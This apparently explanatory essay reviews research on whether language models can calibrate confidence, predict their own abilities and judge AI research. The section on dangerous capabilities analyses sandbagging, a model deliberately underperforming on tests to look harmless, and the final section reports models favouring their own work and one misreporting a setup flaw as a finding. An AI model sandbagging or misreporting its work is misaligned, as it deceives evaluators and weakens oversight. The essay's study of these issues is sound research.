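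The proof applies only to the questions used in training. In cue theory's terms, the model learns from those questions how valid its cues are, and the proof does not cover environments where their validity differs.

### From one subject to another

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on six other question sets covering trivia, obscure facts, school and competition mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science.

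| Training on HotpotQA | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, six other sets | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other sets, rewarding correctness alone left the model worse calibrated than before training, while RLCR roughly halved the original error. RLCR's ECE on those sets was still 0.21, seven times its error on HotpotQA. The AUROC hardly changed, so the model separated its right answers from its wrong ones about as well on unfamiliar subjects, even though its stated confidence no longer matched how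 often it was right.

Training the model on mathematics produced weaker results. RLCR's ECE rose from 0.10 on mathematics to 0.25 elsewhere, and its AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.60. A variant first trained on 500 example solutions with written analyses of their uncertainty did better elsewhere, with an ECE of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.66. But it answered only 43.8% of the unfamiliar questions correctly, compared with 47.8% for the untrained model, possibly because it had lost some of its earlier knowledge.

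The separate classifier is a useful comparison because it also learned from thousands of right and wrong answers. In the mathematics experiment, it discriminated better than plain RLCR on the training subject (0.78 against 0.67) but worse elsewhere (0.55 against 0.60). Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR may transfer better because the model reasons about its uncertainty, because its accuracy keeps changing during training, or because the same network produces both the answer and the confidence. They tested only the first explanation, by telling the HotpotQA model to skip its written analysis of uncertainty. Its ECE on the other sets rose from 0.21 to 0.26, so most of the benefit came from the reward.

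### Confidence before and after reasoning

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) refined the training target. Their method, also called CALIBER, has the model state two confidence estimates in one response, one before it reasons and one after it answers. The first estimate can be based only on the question, so they trained it towards the share of the model's attempts at that question that succeeded. The second can also draw on the model's reasoning, so they trained it towards whether that particular answer was right.

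The researchers trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics problems. They also trained versions with RLCR and other methods on the same problems. The table gives the ECE of the confidence the models stated after answering. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions with four options, and SimpleQA contains questions about obscure facts.

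| Model and training | Mathematics | TriviaQA | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, correctness only | 0.211 | 0.317 | 0.609 | 0.789 |
| 7B, RLCR | 0.092 | 0.161 | 0.149 | 0.546 |
| 7B, CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.082 | 0.093 | 0.296 |
| 30B, correctness only | 0.162 | 0.418 | 0.400 | 0.942 |
| 30B, RLCR | 0.029 | 0.144 | 0.130 | 0.437 |
| 30B, CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.111 | 0.025 | 0.399 |

The best evidence for transfer is the larger CALIBER model's result on GPQA. The model's accuracy fell from 82% on mathematics to 58% on GPQA, but its ECE stayed at about 0.02. Its average confidence must therefore have fallen by about as much as its accuracy, on a subject not included in the calibration training. However, GPQA has only 198 questions, which the model answered 12 times each, and its ECE on trivia was 0.111. The mathematics figures are also slightly too favorable, because Finlay and colleagues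 used the same problems to choose which version of each model to report.

They interpret SimpleQA separately because every model got only about 5% of it right. With so few correct answers, AUROC is less certain, and ECE mostly measures how far average confidence is above 5%. For the smaller CALIBER model, an ECE of 0.296 at 5% accuracy means an average confidence of at most 35%. Averaging SimpleQA with the other sets can hide how much the results differ. Damani and colleagues included it in their six-set average of 0.21, so it may account for a good part of that figure.

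A useful check is whether a model's confidence gets a better Brier score than using the model's true accuracy on that set as the confidence for every question. The Brier score of this constant confidence is accuracy times the error rate.

| CALIBER model and test | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score of the best constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, TriviaQA | 63.0% | 0.173 | 0.233 |
| 7B, GPQA | 38.2% | 0.246 | 0.236 |
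| 7B, SimpleQA | 5.0% | 0.163 | 0.048 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 57.0% | 0.170 | 0.245 |
| 30B, GPQA | 58.0% | 0.205 | 0.244 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.214 | 0.047 |

This standard is demanding because nobody knows the right constant before testing a new subject. Both models beat it easily on trivia, but only the larger one beat it on GPQA, and neither came close on SimpleQA.

One of the rival methods shows how misleading a good calibration score on the training subject can be. The 30B model trained to give its confidence only before reasoning had an ECE of 0.023 on mathematics, almost as good as CALIBER's, but its AUROC was 0.508, barely above chance. Its scores on all four sets are what we would expect if it gave about 80% confidence to every answer. That would be nearly right for mathematics, where it got 83% of the answers right, but 18 or 19 points too high on TriviaQA and GPQA, and 76 points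 too high on SimpleQA.

A model can also discriminate well on its training subject and still transfer badly. Finlay and colleagues trained a version of CALIBER with the two targets swapped. On mathematics, the swapped 7B model had a slightly lower ECE than the original (0.024 against 0.028) and nearly the same AUROC (0.790 against 0.806). But the swapped version had a higher ECE on all three unfamiliar sets at both model sizes, including 0.529 against 0.296 on SimpleQA at 7B. The mathematics results alone would have given little reason to choose the original, which transferred better.

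Finlay and colleagues suggest that by making an estimate before reasoning, the model may learn to detect cues in the question, such as its subject, format or difficulty. If so, it may have learned something like the "unfamiliar ground" cue that could let confidence transfer. They have not tested this explanation directly.

### Weighing evidence in another field

In those experiments, the models judged their own answers. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge scientific hypotheses instead. In a typical case, the hypothesis is that a cancer drug increases the activity of a certain gene in one line of stomach cancer cells. The model sees up to 16 related results, such as the drug's effect on the same gene in lung and skin cancer cells, and states the probability that the hypothesis is true. The correct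 answer comes from a real experiment whose result the model doesn't see.

The cases come from three fields: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to grow, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. Leading models tended to rank true hypotheses above false ones, but their probabilities were too low on average. Claude Opus 5 had an AUROC of 0.75 and a Brier score of 0.277, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.74 and 0.288. Exactly half the hypotheses in each field were true, so answering 50% every time would have given a better Brier score of 0.25.

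Igoe and colleagues then trained a classifier, built from the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, to predict whether each hypothesis was true. To measure transfer, they trained it on two fields and tested it on the third. The table gives two parts of the Brier score: reliability (squared calibration error, lower is better) and resolution (discrimination, higher is better).

| Field left out of training | Reliability: untrained model | Reliability: trained on the other two | Reliability: trained on all three | Resolution: untrained model | Resolution: trained on the other two | Resolution: trained on all three |
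|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | 0.128 | 0.021 | 0.004 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.047 |
| Genes needed for growth | 0.085 | 0.035 | 0.008 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.086 |
| Genetic variants | 0.116 | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.105 |

Training on the other two fields produced 58% to 86% of the improvement in reliability from training on all three, but almost none of the improvement in resolution. Igoe and colleagues conclude that calibration transferred but discrimination did not.

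However, they had balanced every field so that half of its hypotheses were true, and they acknowledge that this may explain why the classifier stayed calibrated. It could have learned from two fields that about half of all hypotheses are true, which was also true in the third.

Comparing the classifier with a constant forecast of 50% shows how much this could explain. On the field left out of training, the classifier's Brier score was 0.254 for drug effects, 0.234 for genes needed for growth and 0.299 for genetic variants. The constant forecast scores 0.25 in every field, so it does about as well as the classifier on drug effects, worse on genes needed for growth and much better on genetic variants. By the measure that Igoe and colleagues use, the classifier kept 70%, 46% and 26% of the improvement in Brier score. The constant forecast would have kept 72%, 31% and 51%, with perfect reliability.

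A better test would leave out a field with a different share of true hypotheses. If only 10% of that field's hypotheses were true, a model that centred its probabilities on 50% in every field would give probabilities about 40 points too high on average, while a model that had learned to assess the evidence would give lower ones. Such fields are easy to find because the original data were unbalanced, which is why Igoe and colleagues balanced the cases.

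The remaining calibration was also far from perfect. The typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency, calculated as the square root of reliability, was about 15 percentage points for drug effects, 19 for genes needed for growth and 23 for genetic variants.

The classifier also tended to overreact to single results. Igoe and colleagues compared how far each new result moved a model's probability with how far it should have moved it. They expressed this as a slope, where 1 is ideal and lower values mean overreaction. The classifier trained on all three fields had the best Brier score of any model but a slope of only 0.41. A version trained by reinforcement learning to state its probability directly had a slope of 0.89. A model can therefore be well calibrated on average without weighing each piece of evidence correctly.

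Part of the discrimination that failed to transfer was probably field-specific knowledge. The classifier trained on all three fields gave the correct verdict on a genetic variant an average probability of 73% before it received any evidence about that variant. Igoe and colleagues attribute this to links between neighbouring variants. A classifier that had never trained on genetic variants could not have learned such a shortcut, even if it was good at weighing evidence.

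Discrimination held up in RLCR but calibration got worse, the opposite of the pattern in biology. This may be because accuracy differed greatly between the RLCR question sets, which made them a stronger test of the stated percentages, while the biology fields all had the same base rate. A model judging its own answers may also be able to use cues that work in many subjects, such as whether its reasoning reached a clear conclusion, whereas judging a hypothesis about a gene depends more on knowing the field.

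### Is there a general signal of correctness?

If models had a single internal signal for "this answer is right", a probe trained on one subject could detect it on any other. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on 11 models. They trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. The models read these answers instead of writing their own. On TruthfulQA questions not used in training, the probes distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97.

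Cho and colleagues then applied simpler probes, limited to five dimensions of each model's internal state, to three other sets about science, common sense and the truth of factual claims. They also trained probes on several sets together and tested them on a set left out of training. The table gives average AUROC for some of the models.

| Model | TruthfulQA | Other sets, trained on TruthfulQA only | Other sets, joint training |
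|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Probes trained only on TruthfulQA did poorly elsewhere, and the one for Mistral 7B was worse than chance. They did even worse on HaluEval, which pairs questions and passages with true or invented answers. Their AUROC there was between 0.18 and 0.47, where chance is 0.5, so they tended to rate the invented answers as more likely to be right than the true ones. Some models in Laubrock's authorship study also ranked chat messages backwards. When Cho and colleagues retrained a probe on HaluEval, its AUROC reached 0.99.

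The information was therefore present in the model's internal states, but the first probe had learned the wrong direction for detecting it. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.08. This alone would suggest a score near chance. The lowest scores were below chance, so some of the features that indicated a correct answer on TruthfulQA must have indicated an invented one on HaluEval. The new probe's score of 0.99 doesn't prove that it detects truth, because the invented answers might share an easily recognised style.

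Joint training helped most models a great deal, which fits the theorem by Wald and colleagues about learning from many environments. It barely helped the three GPT-2 models, which reached only 0.50 to 0.56. They were the only models in this comparison with fewer than a billion parameters and the only ones without instruction tuning, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

### How far do predictors transfer?

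Some transfer is possible between similar sets of questions. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) describes a probe trained on known answers to estimate confidence from a model's internal states after it answers. A second predictor was then trained to reproduce those estimates from the states before the model answers. On factual questions, the second predictor had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.133, compared with 0.161 for an ordinary probe on the same earlier states and 0.104 for the probe on the states after answering.

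Kale then trained the second predictor on two sets of questions and tested it on a third in the same domain, such as factual recall. With 500 training examples, its ECE on the third set was between 0.25 and 0.31 across five open models, slightly better than an ordinary probe's on each model. Its ECE on the sets it was trained on was 0.16 to 0.23, so the error rose by about 0.08 or 0.09 even on similar questions. When Kale moved predictors between facts, logic and mathematics, he found no stable improvement over ordinary probes, which he reports as a negative result. Results varied with the model and the amount of training.

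That failure is more striking because the sets had similar base rates, which should have made it easier for a probability scale to transfer, as in the biology study. Kale selected questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of a set.

The same selection makes his figures for commercial models hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence before answering had an ECE of 0.07 on facts, 0.19 on mathematics and 0.34 on logic. These differences may reflect how the questions were chosen rather than how well the model knows its own abilities in each subject. If a model normally gets 90% of mathematics problems right, a set on which it can score at most 65% must contain too many of the problems it fails. A model that reasonably gave 90% confidence on every problem would then look overconfident by at least 25 points. The choice of questions would have created that error,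 as it did with the quiz writer's surprising pairs of cities.

### Which internal features transfer better?

In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 kinds of internal feature across seven question sets and five models. When a probe's training and test questions came from the same set, the best features included raw internal states and attention, which measures how much the model draws on each part of the text. A simple linear probe was usually enough, and most of the benefit came from the first 128 to 256 labelled examples.

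The probes ranked differently when the questions changed. All of them lost discrimination on average, especially between formats, for example from short answers to multiple choice. But probes that used compact features, such as a measure of how much the internal states vary or the ten highest token probabilities, lost less than those that used raw internal states. More complex probes also tended to transfer worse than linear ones. A raw internal state contains thousands of numbers, so a probe has many chances to find one that correlates with correct answers in a single question set by coincidence. Compressing the state reduces those chances.

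Srey and colleagues next trained probes on all seven sets and used them to check single claims in longer texts about people, cities, films and other subjects. The better probes could still separate true from false claims to some extent, without any labelled examples from the new texts. On average they did about as well as methods that need no training, but the results varied by model and subject, and some were close to chance. A probe that transfers on average may therefore still fail on a new subject, and testing whether it does requires known answers from that subject.

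### Scale, ranking and recognising ignorance

A model could transfer three different abilities to an unfamiliar subject: giving probabilities that match how often its answers are right, ranking those answers by how likely they are to be right, and identifying questions it can't answer.

A model's probabilities often need adjustment, but this is easy when answers are available. Igoe and colleagues fitted a two-parameter correction to labelled cases in each biology field, which improved Claude Opus 5's Brier score from 0.277 to 0.200 and hardly changed its ranking of the hypotheses. They note that the correction needs representative past outcomes and may fail after a distribution shift. For a subject without such outcomes, the model's uncorrected probabilities must already be well calibrated. CALIBER's result on GPQA shows that this is possible, but its larger errors on TriviaQA and SimpleQA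 show that it is not reliable.

Such a correction can't improve ranking, because it applies the same increasing function to every probability. Models that judge their own answers have the best record on ranking. RLCR kept nearly all of its AUROC outside HotpotQA, and the larger CALIBER model had an AUROC of 0.73 on GPQA and 0.86 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.80 on mathematics. But how well these models rank their answers depends on how people chose the questions. Cho and colleagues measured Qwen2 7B's confidence with the P(True) method and found an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 on three ordinary sets but only 0.48 on TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA deliberately uses questions that tempt people into believing something false, so a model that has learned the popular belief will be confident in the wrong answer.

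There is weaker evidence that models can detect when they lack the answer. The smaller CALIBER model's average confidence fell from about 78% on mathematics to at most 35% on SimpleQA. But its accuracy fell from 78% to 5%, so its confidence dropped by little more than half as much as it should have. The larger model trained only for correctness was still almost certain of its answers, with an ECE of 0.94 at 5% accuracy.

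Damani and colleagues found another sign of overconfidence by asking the same question repeatedly and adding up the model's confidence in each different answer. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 100%. RLCR's totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar datasets, where the model was sometimes highly confident in several contradictory answers. This check can reveal overconfidence without an answer key, so researchers could also use it on questions that nobody can yet score. Passing the check is much weaker evidence of good calibration, because a model's confidence can total 100% even when most of it is in a wrong answer.

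## Can models predict what they are able to do?

In three experiments on programming tasks, Barkan and colleagues found that every model they tested was overconfident about its own abilities, though most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. One might have expected models to underrate themselves, since much of their training text describes older and weaker systems.

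### Before the first attempt

In the first experiment, the 1,140 tasks came from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python problems that each describe a function to write. The prompt told the model not to solve the problem yet and warned that failing it later would lead to "a very costly mistake". The model replied with only a percentage.

Barkan and colleagues tested Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models, and ordered each family by general capability. Among the Llama and GPT models, neither overconfidence nor AUROC showed a trend. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with every step up in capability and AUROC seemed to rise. But most Claude models had lower AUROCs than several of the Llama and GPT models.

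Falling overconfidence is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it may seem. If every model in a family predicted 90% success while actual success rose from 40% to 60%, overconfidence would fall from 50 points to 30 without any model predicting its own results better. AUROC can't rise this way, because it rises only when confidence better separates the tasks a model solves from the ones it fails.

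The researchers switched off hidden reasoning in the models that have it. Otherwise a model could have solved the whole task before giving a percentage, which would then not have been a forecast. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how well these models predict their success when they can reason first.

### Learning from failed contracts

In the second experiment, each model played a software contractor who received nine offers in a row. Each contract was a BigCodeBench task that paid $1 if the code passed all its tests and cost $1 if it didn't. The model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined each offer. Earlier contracts, code and outcomes stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from them without retraining.

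To build the contracts, Barkan and colleagues took 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, adjusting the tasks slightly for two models released later. Each of nine tasks could be either kind, which gives $2^9 = 512$ possible sequences. The experiment used each sequence once, drawing the tasks at random, so half the contracts were within a model's ability. Accepting all or none of them would earn nothing on average, while perfect choices would earn 50 cents per contract.

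Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted most contracts at first, but by the fifth it accepted only about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates, and its profits stayed near zero. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnets. Yet AUROC improved only slightly in the models that earned more, and not at all in Sonnet 3.5.

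A model can earn more without ranking tasks better because profit depends on where it draws the line between accepting and declining. Let $h$ be the share of solvable contracts that it accepts and $f$ the share of unsolvable ones. Since half the contracts are of each kind, the expected profit in dollars per contract is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{profit}] = \tfrac{1}{2}h - \tfrac{1}{2}f$$

Suppose a model can solve half the tasks it is offered, and each contract it accepts earns $1 if it succeeds and loses $1 if it fails. It gives 95% confidence to four fifths of the solvable tasks and two fifths of the unsolvable ones, and 80% to all the others, so its AUROC is 0.70. If it accepts whenever its confidence is above 75%, it accepts everything and earns nothing overall. After some failures, it lowers every estimate by ten percentage points, to 85% and 70%. It then accepts only the first group and earns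 (0.8 − 0.4)/2, or an average of 20 cents per contract offered. Its AUROC is still 0.70, and its mean confidence is 79%, which is still 29 percentage points above its success rate.

Something similar happened in the experiment. No model's average estimate fell to 50%, but a modest drop led some models to decline many more contracts. It is surprising in one way that the estimates didn't fall further. After accepting eight contracts, a model would have had about four failures on record in the conversation, and reporting that success rate would have made it roughly calibrated. This kind of second-order confidence could in theory carry over to unfamiliar questions, but the models used it only partly.

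The 75% line in the example reflects caution. Someone who cared only about average profit would accept any contract with better than even odds. Barkan and colleagues estimated each model's caution from the lowest confidence $p$ at which it accepted contracts. If $u(w)$ is the value the model places on having $w$ dollars, then at that threshold

$$p\,u(w+1) + (1-p)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

If $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=1$, a threshold of 75% implies $u(-1)=-3$, so losing a dollar counts three times as much as gaining one. All the models weighed losses more heavily than gains, and a threshold correctly predicted most of their decisions. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their estimates, and that the problem was inaccurate estimates.

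That conclusion is plausible, but the test for it was easy to pass. One requirement was that more money always have a higher value. The equation guarantees this for any threshold between 0 and 100%, because each added dollar is worth $(1-p)/p$ times the one before. The models also wrote their percentage and their decision on the same line, so they may have fitted the decision to the number they had just written. The prompt also included an instruction to decline any contract they weren't confident about, and following it would make even a model with no risk preferences look cautious.

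The prompt also stated that accepting a contract and then failing was a sign of overconfidence, so the better results come from feedback combined with advice on how to use it. A model that declines a contract gets no feedback on whether it could have done the work, just as Hogarth's manager never learns about rejected applicants, so the feedback can correct overconfidence but not excessive caution.

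### Confidence during long tasks

For the third experiment, Barkan and colleagues used 499 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, excluding one because of a technical issue. In each problem, the model has to fix a reported fault in existing code. The models worked as agents, running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. They could run up to 70 commands per task, and they estimated their chance of success after each one and again after submitting their work. The researchers told them in the prompt that the accuracy of these estimates mattered more than solving the task.

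In most of the ten models, the estimates did not improve as the model read the code and tried things out. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. Four of the ten, all OpenAI models, discriminated significantly better after submitting than after the first command.

The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early and then fell below its starting point. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would eventually solve, which at first separated those tasks from the ones they would fail. But their confidence on the tasks they would fail kept rising slowly until the two groups overlapped again. Several Sonnet models were better at telling successes from failures when asked to assess their work after submitting it.

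A learned cue could produce this pattern. Agents find a suspicious line, edit it and see a test pass in many attempts that fail, as well as in those that succeed. An agent that treats each of these signs of progress as evidence of success will become more confident the longer it works. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o was far more confident after answering questions than before, which fits this explanation, but neither study identified the cues.

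In the third experiment, models trained to reason were no less overconfident than the others and no better at discrimination. Unlike the first two experiments, this one allowed hidden reasoning, so the ban on reasoning probably doesn't explain the overconfidence in those two. The experiments had no human participants, so we can't conclude from them whether programmers would have done better.

### How fast the facts change

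The newest models that Barkan and colleagues tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025. The abilities of AI models have changed a great deal since then, and the best-known measure of the change comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. Skilled people attempt a set of software tasks, and METR uses the time they take as a measure of difficulty. It then has a model try each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

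$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not the time a model spends working. METR notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

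The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. GPT-5, released that August, reached around 2 hours and 17 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

Suppose a model estimates its own horizon from text that is a year out of date. If $\beta$ is 1, it will estimate a 9% chance of success on a task that it actually completes half the time, and a 50% chance on a task a tenth as long, which it completes 91% of the time. In both cases it is underconfident by 41 points. Its estimates for very short and very long tasks would hardly be affected, because the outdated and actual horizons both predict nearly certain success on very short tasks and nearly certain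 failure on very long ones.

People who follow AI closely also struggle to predict what models will be able to do. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January software forecasts much too conservative. The longest horizon had been about five hours when Cotra made them, and METR had since estimated Claude Opus 4.6's at about 12 hours (95% confidence interval: 5.3 to 66). The November figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's original 24, but it comes from different tasks, so we can't tell from it whether the original forecast or the revised view was more accurate.

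Even with an up-to-date estimate of its time horizon, a model would still have to predict which tasks near that horizon it could do. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which are near GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model that assigned a 50% chance of success to every such task would have a Brier score of 0.25. If it correctly sorted the tasks into these thirds, and the mixed tasks had even odds, its score would fall to about 0.08.

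The time a task takes people is also a better guide to its difficulty for AI at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely changes between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

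The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The analysis did not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time as well as the horizons.

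Models may perform very differently on ordinary work than on METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR warns that models do worse when people judge their work as a whole. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. A model that had read recent reports about time horizons could therefore easily overestimate its ability to do messy real work.

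### Why aren't models underconfident?

If training text makes models look weaker than they are, one possible explanation for the overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found is that models don't use what they have read about AI when they make these estimates. In cue theory, confidence depends on the reference class, and for a Python problem that class may come more from manuals and forums than from reports on language models. In manuals and forums, a working solution usually follows the problem, because people mostly publish code that works. A model that judged its chances by how often such problems have solutions would be confident regardless of its own skill.

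Post-training may also outweigh the outdated text. Damani and colleagues argued that rewards that count only correct answers encourage overconfident guessing. Developers also have little reason to reward a model for doubting that it can help.

The choice of tasks could matter just as much. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that benchmarks are often made difficult enough to measure progress over earlier models, which a set of tasks that most models could solve would not do. The model is then in the same position as the students whose quiz writer preferred surprising questions. In the contract experiment, half the tasks were explicitly chosen from those that every model had failed.

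Strict marking adds to the overconfidence. In the contract experiment, code that failed a single test received the same penalty as code that did nothing. If a function has five independent tests and a 95% chance of passing each one, it passes all five only 77% of the time. A model that estimates whether it can broadly do the task will give a figure closer to 95%.

Even if these explanations are right, outdated text could also affect the estimates. Measured overconfidence is the combined effect of all the influences on an estimate, so old text could lower a model's confidence by ten points while the choice of tasks and post-training raise it by thirty. The results are evidence against outdated text being the main influence on coding estimates, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

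Asking a model to estimate how long its own work will take would help to separate these influences. A model that simply overrates itself should underestimate the time, while one that relies on human accounts of programming should overestimate it, perhaps several times over, because agents work much faster than people. Putting current benchmark results in the prompt could also help. If outdated cues hold confidence down, the results should raise it, most of all in models with the earliest training cutoffs.

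### Estimates of dangerous capabilities

Whether models can predict their own abilities matters more when the task is a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. Developers and outside evaluators test models for these abilities, and a model's own estimate would be useful if it predicted the test results. Barkan and colleagues tested only ordinary programming tasks but suggest extending their method to dangerous ones.

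If a model underestimates its abilities, a developer who relies on that estimate might release it with too few safeguards. An overestimate could lead to needless restrictions, or to misplaced trust in the model's ability to find weaknesses in a system it is meant to defend.

A model's overconfidence can also reduce some risks. In a cyberattack, a failed step may alert the defenders, so an agent that overestimates its chances is less useful to an attacker. Small errors in these estimates compound when a plan has many steps. For a plan with ten independent steps, an estimated success rate of 98% per step implies an 82% chance of completing the plan, but a real rate of 90% gives only a 35% chance.

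Overconfidence could also expose a model that deliberately underperforms on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the tasks but predicts that it can solve 90%. If it aims for 45% to look harmless, it will deliberately fail half the tasks and end up with 30%. Barkan and colleagues think current models would miss their targets by enough for evaluators to notice.

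But this protection is unreliable. The Sonnet models became much more selective within a few contracts, though they remained overconfident and were little better at ranking the tasks. A cautious rule for when to act can make up for poor self-knowledge. An attacking agent may not get several failures to learn from, but it could practise somewhere safe first. Barkan and colleagues also warn that calibration may improve quickly in future models.

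How well a model predicts its own coding success is a better guide to its self-estimates in cybersecurity than in biology. Much cyber work consists of writing and running code, and a computer can often check whether it succeeded. METR includes cybersecurity in its time-horizon tasks. But unlike a Python exercise, a defended system responds to an intruder. In biology, the practical concern is often whether a model could help a person do something, which depends on the person's skill and equipment as well as the model's knowledge. Accurate predictions about coding are not evidence that a model can predict how much it would help that person.

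METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons outside software, but at different levels, and expects horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Calibration also tends to get worse on unfamiliar subjects. Poor calibration on code can therefore be a reason to distrust a model's estimate of its dangerous abilities, but good calibration on code would be a weak reason to trust it.

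### Models as judges of AI research

Companies have also begun to use models to judge how much AI contributes to their research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used ratings by its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

The low figure for February provides a partial check. Let $x$ be the true share of work that Claude led, $s$ the share of this work that the raters recognise, and $f$ the share of other work that they wrongly credit to Claude. The raters will then report

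$$\text{reported share} = s\,x + f\,(1-x)$$

If $f$ had been large, the February figure would have been large too, even if Claude had led nothing. If the error rates were the same in both months, false credit explains at most about one of the 26 points. The true share might be higher than 26%, since raters who recognise only 70% of Claude's work would report 26% when the real figure was about 36%. This argument fails if the raters' errors changed between the two months, which could have happened if, for example, by August Claude was writing more of the records the raters read and giving itself a larger part in them.

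Models tend to favour their own work. Epoch AI, a research group, tested six models on tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that models preferred their own output to better work by people. None of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

Cue theory could explain this preference. A model writes what fits its learned cues for good work, so if it uses the same cues to compare its draft with a person's, its draft has an advantage. If the cues miss a fault during writing, they will miss it again during the comparison. The model might also recognise and favour its own style. Asking it to compare a person's work with an unrelated model's would help to distinguish these explanations.

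A model that misjudges an experiment can also misjudge what AI can do. In an earlier round of Epoch's tests, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Hong and colleagues recognised that a flaw in the setup had caused the failures. Astra, a recent model, had underrated other models for a reason unrelated to outdated text.

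Models also seem to be weaker judges when no automatic check exists. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of METR's tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Deciding who led a piece of research is probably closer to these tasks than to checking whether code runs.

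METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), and METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. This outside estimate makes a large contribution from Claude more believable, but it doesn't confirm that Claude leads 26% of the projects, since research could also speed up if Claude made the people who lead them much faster.

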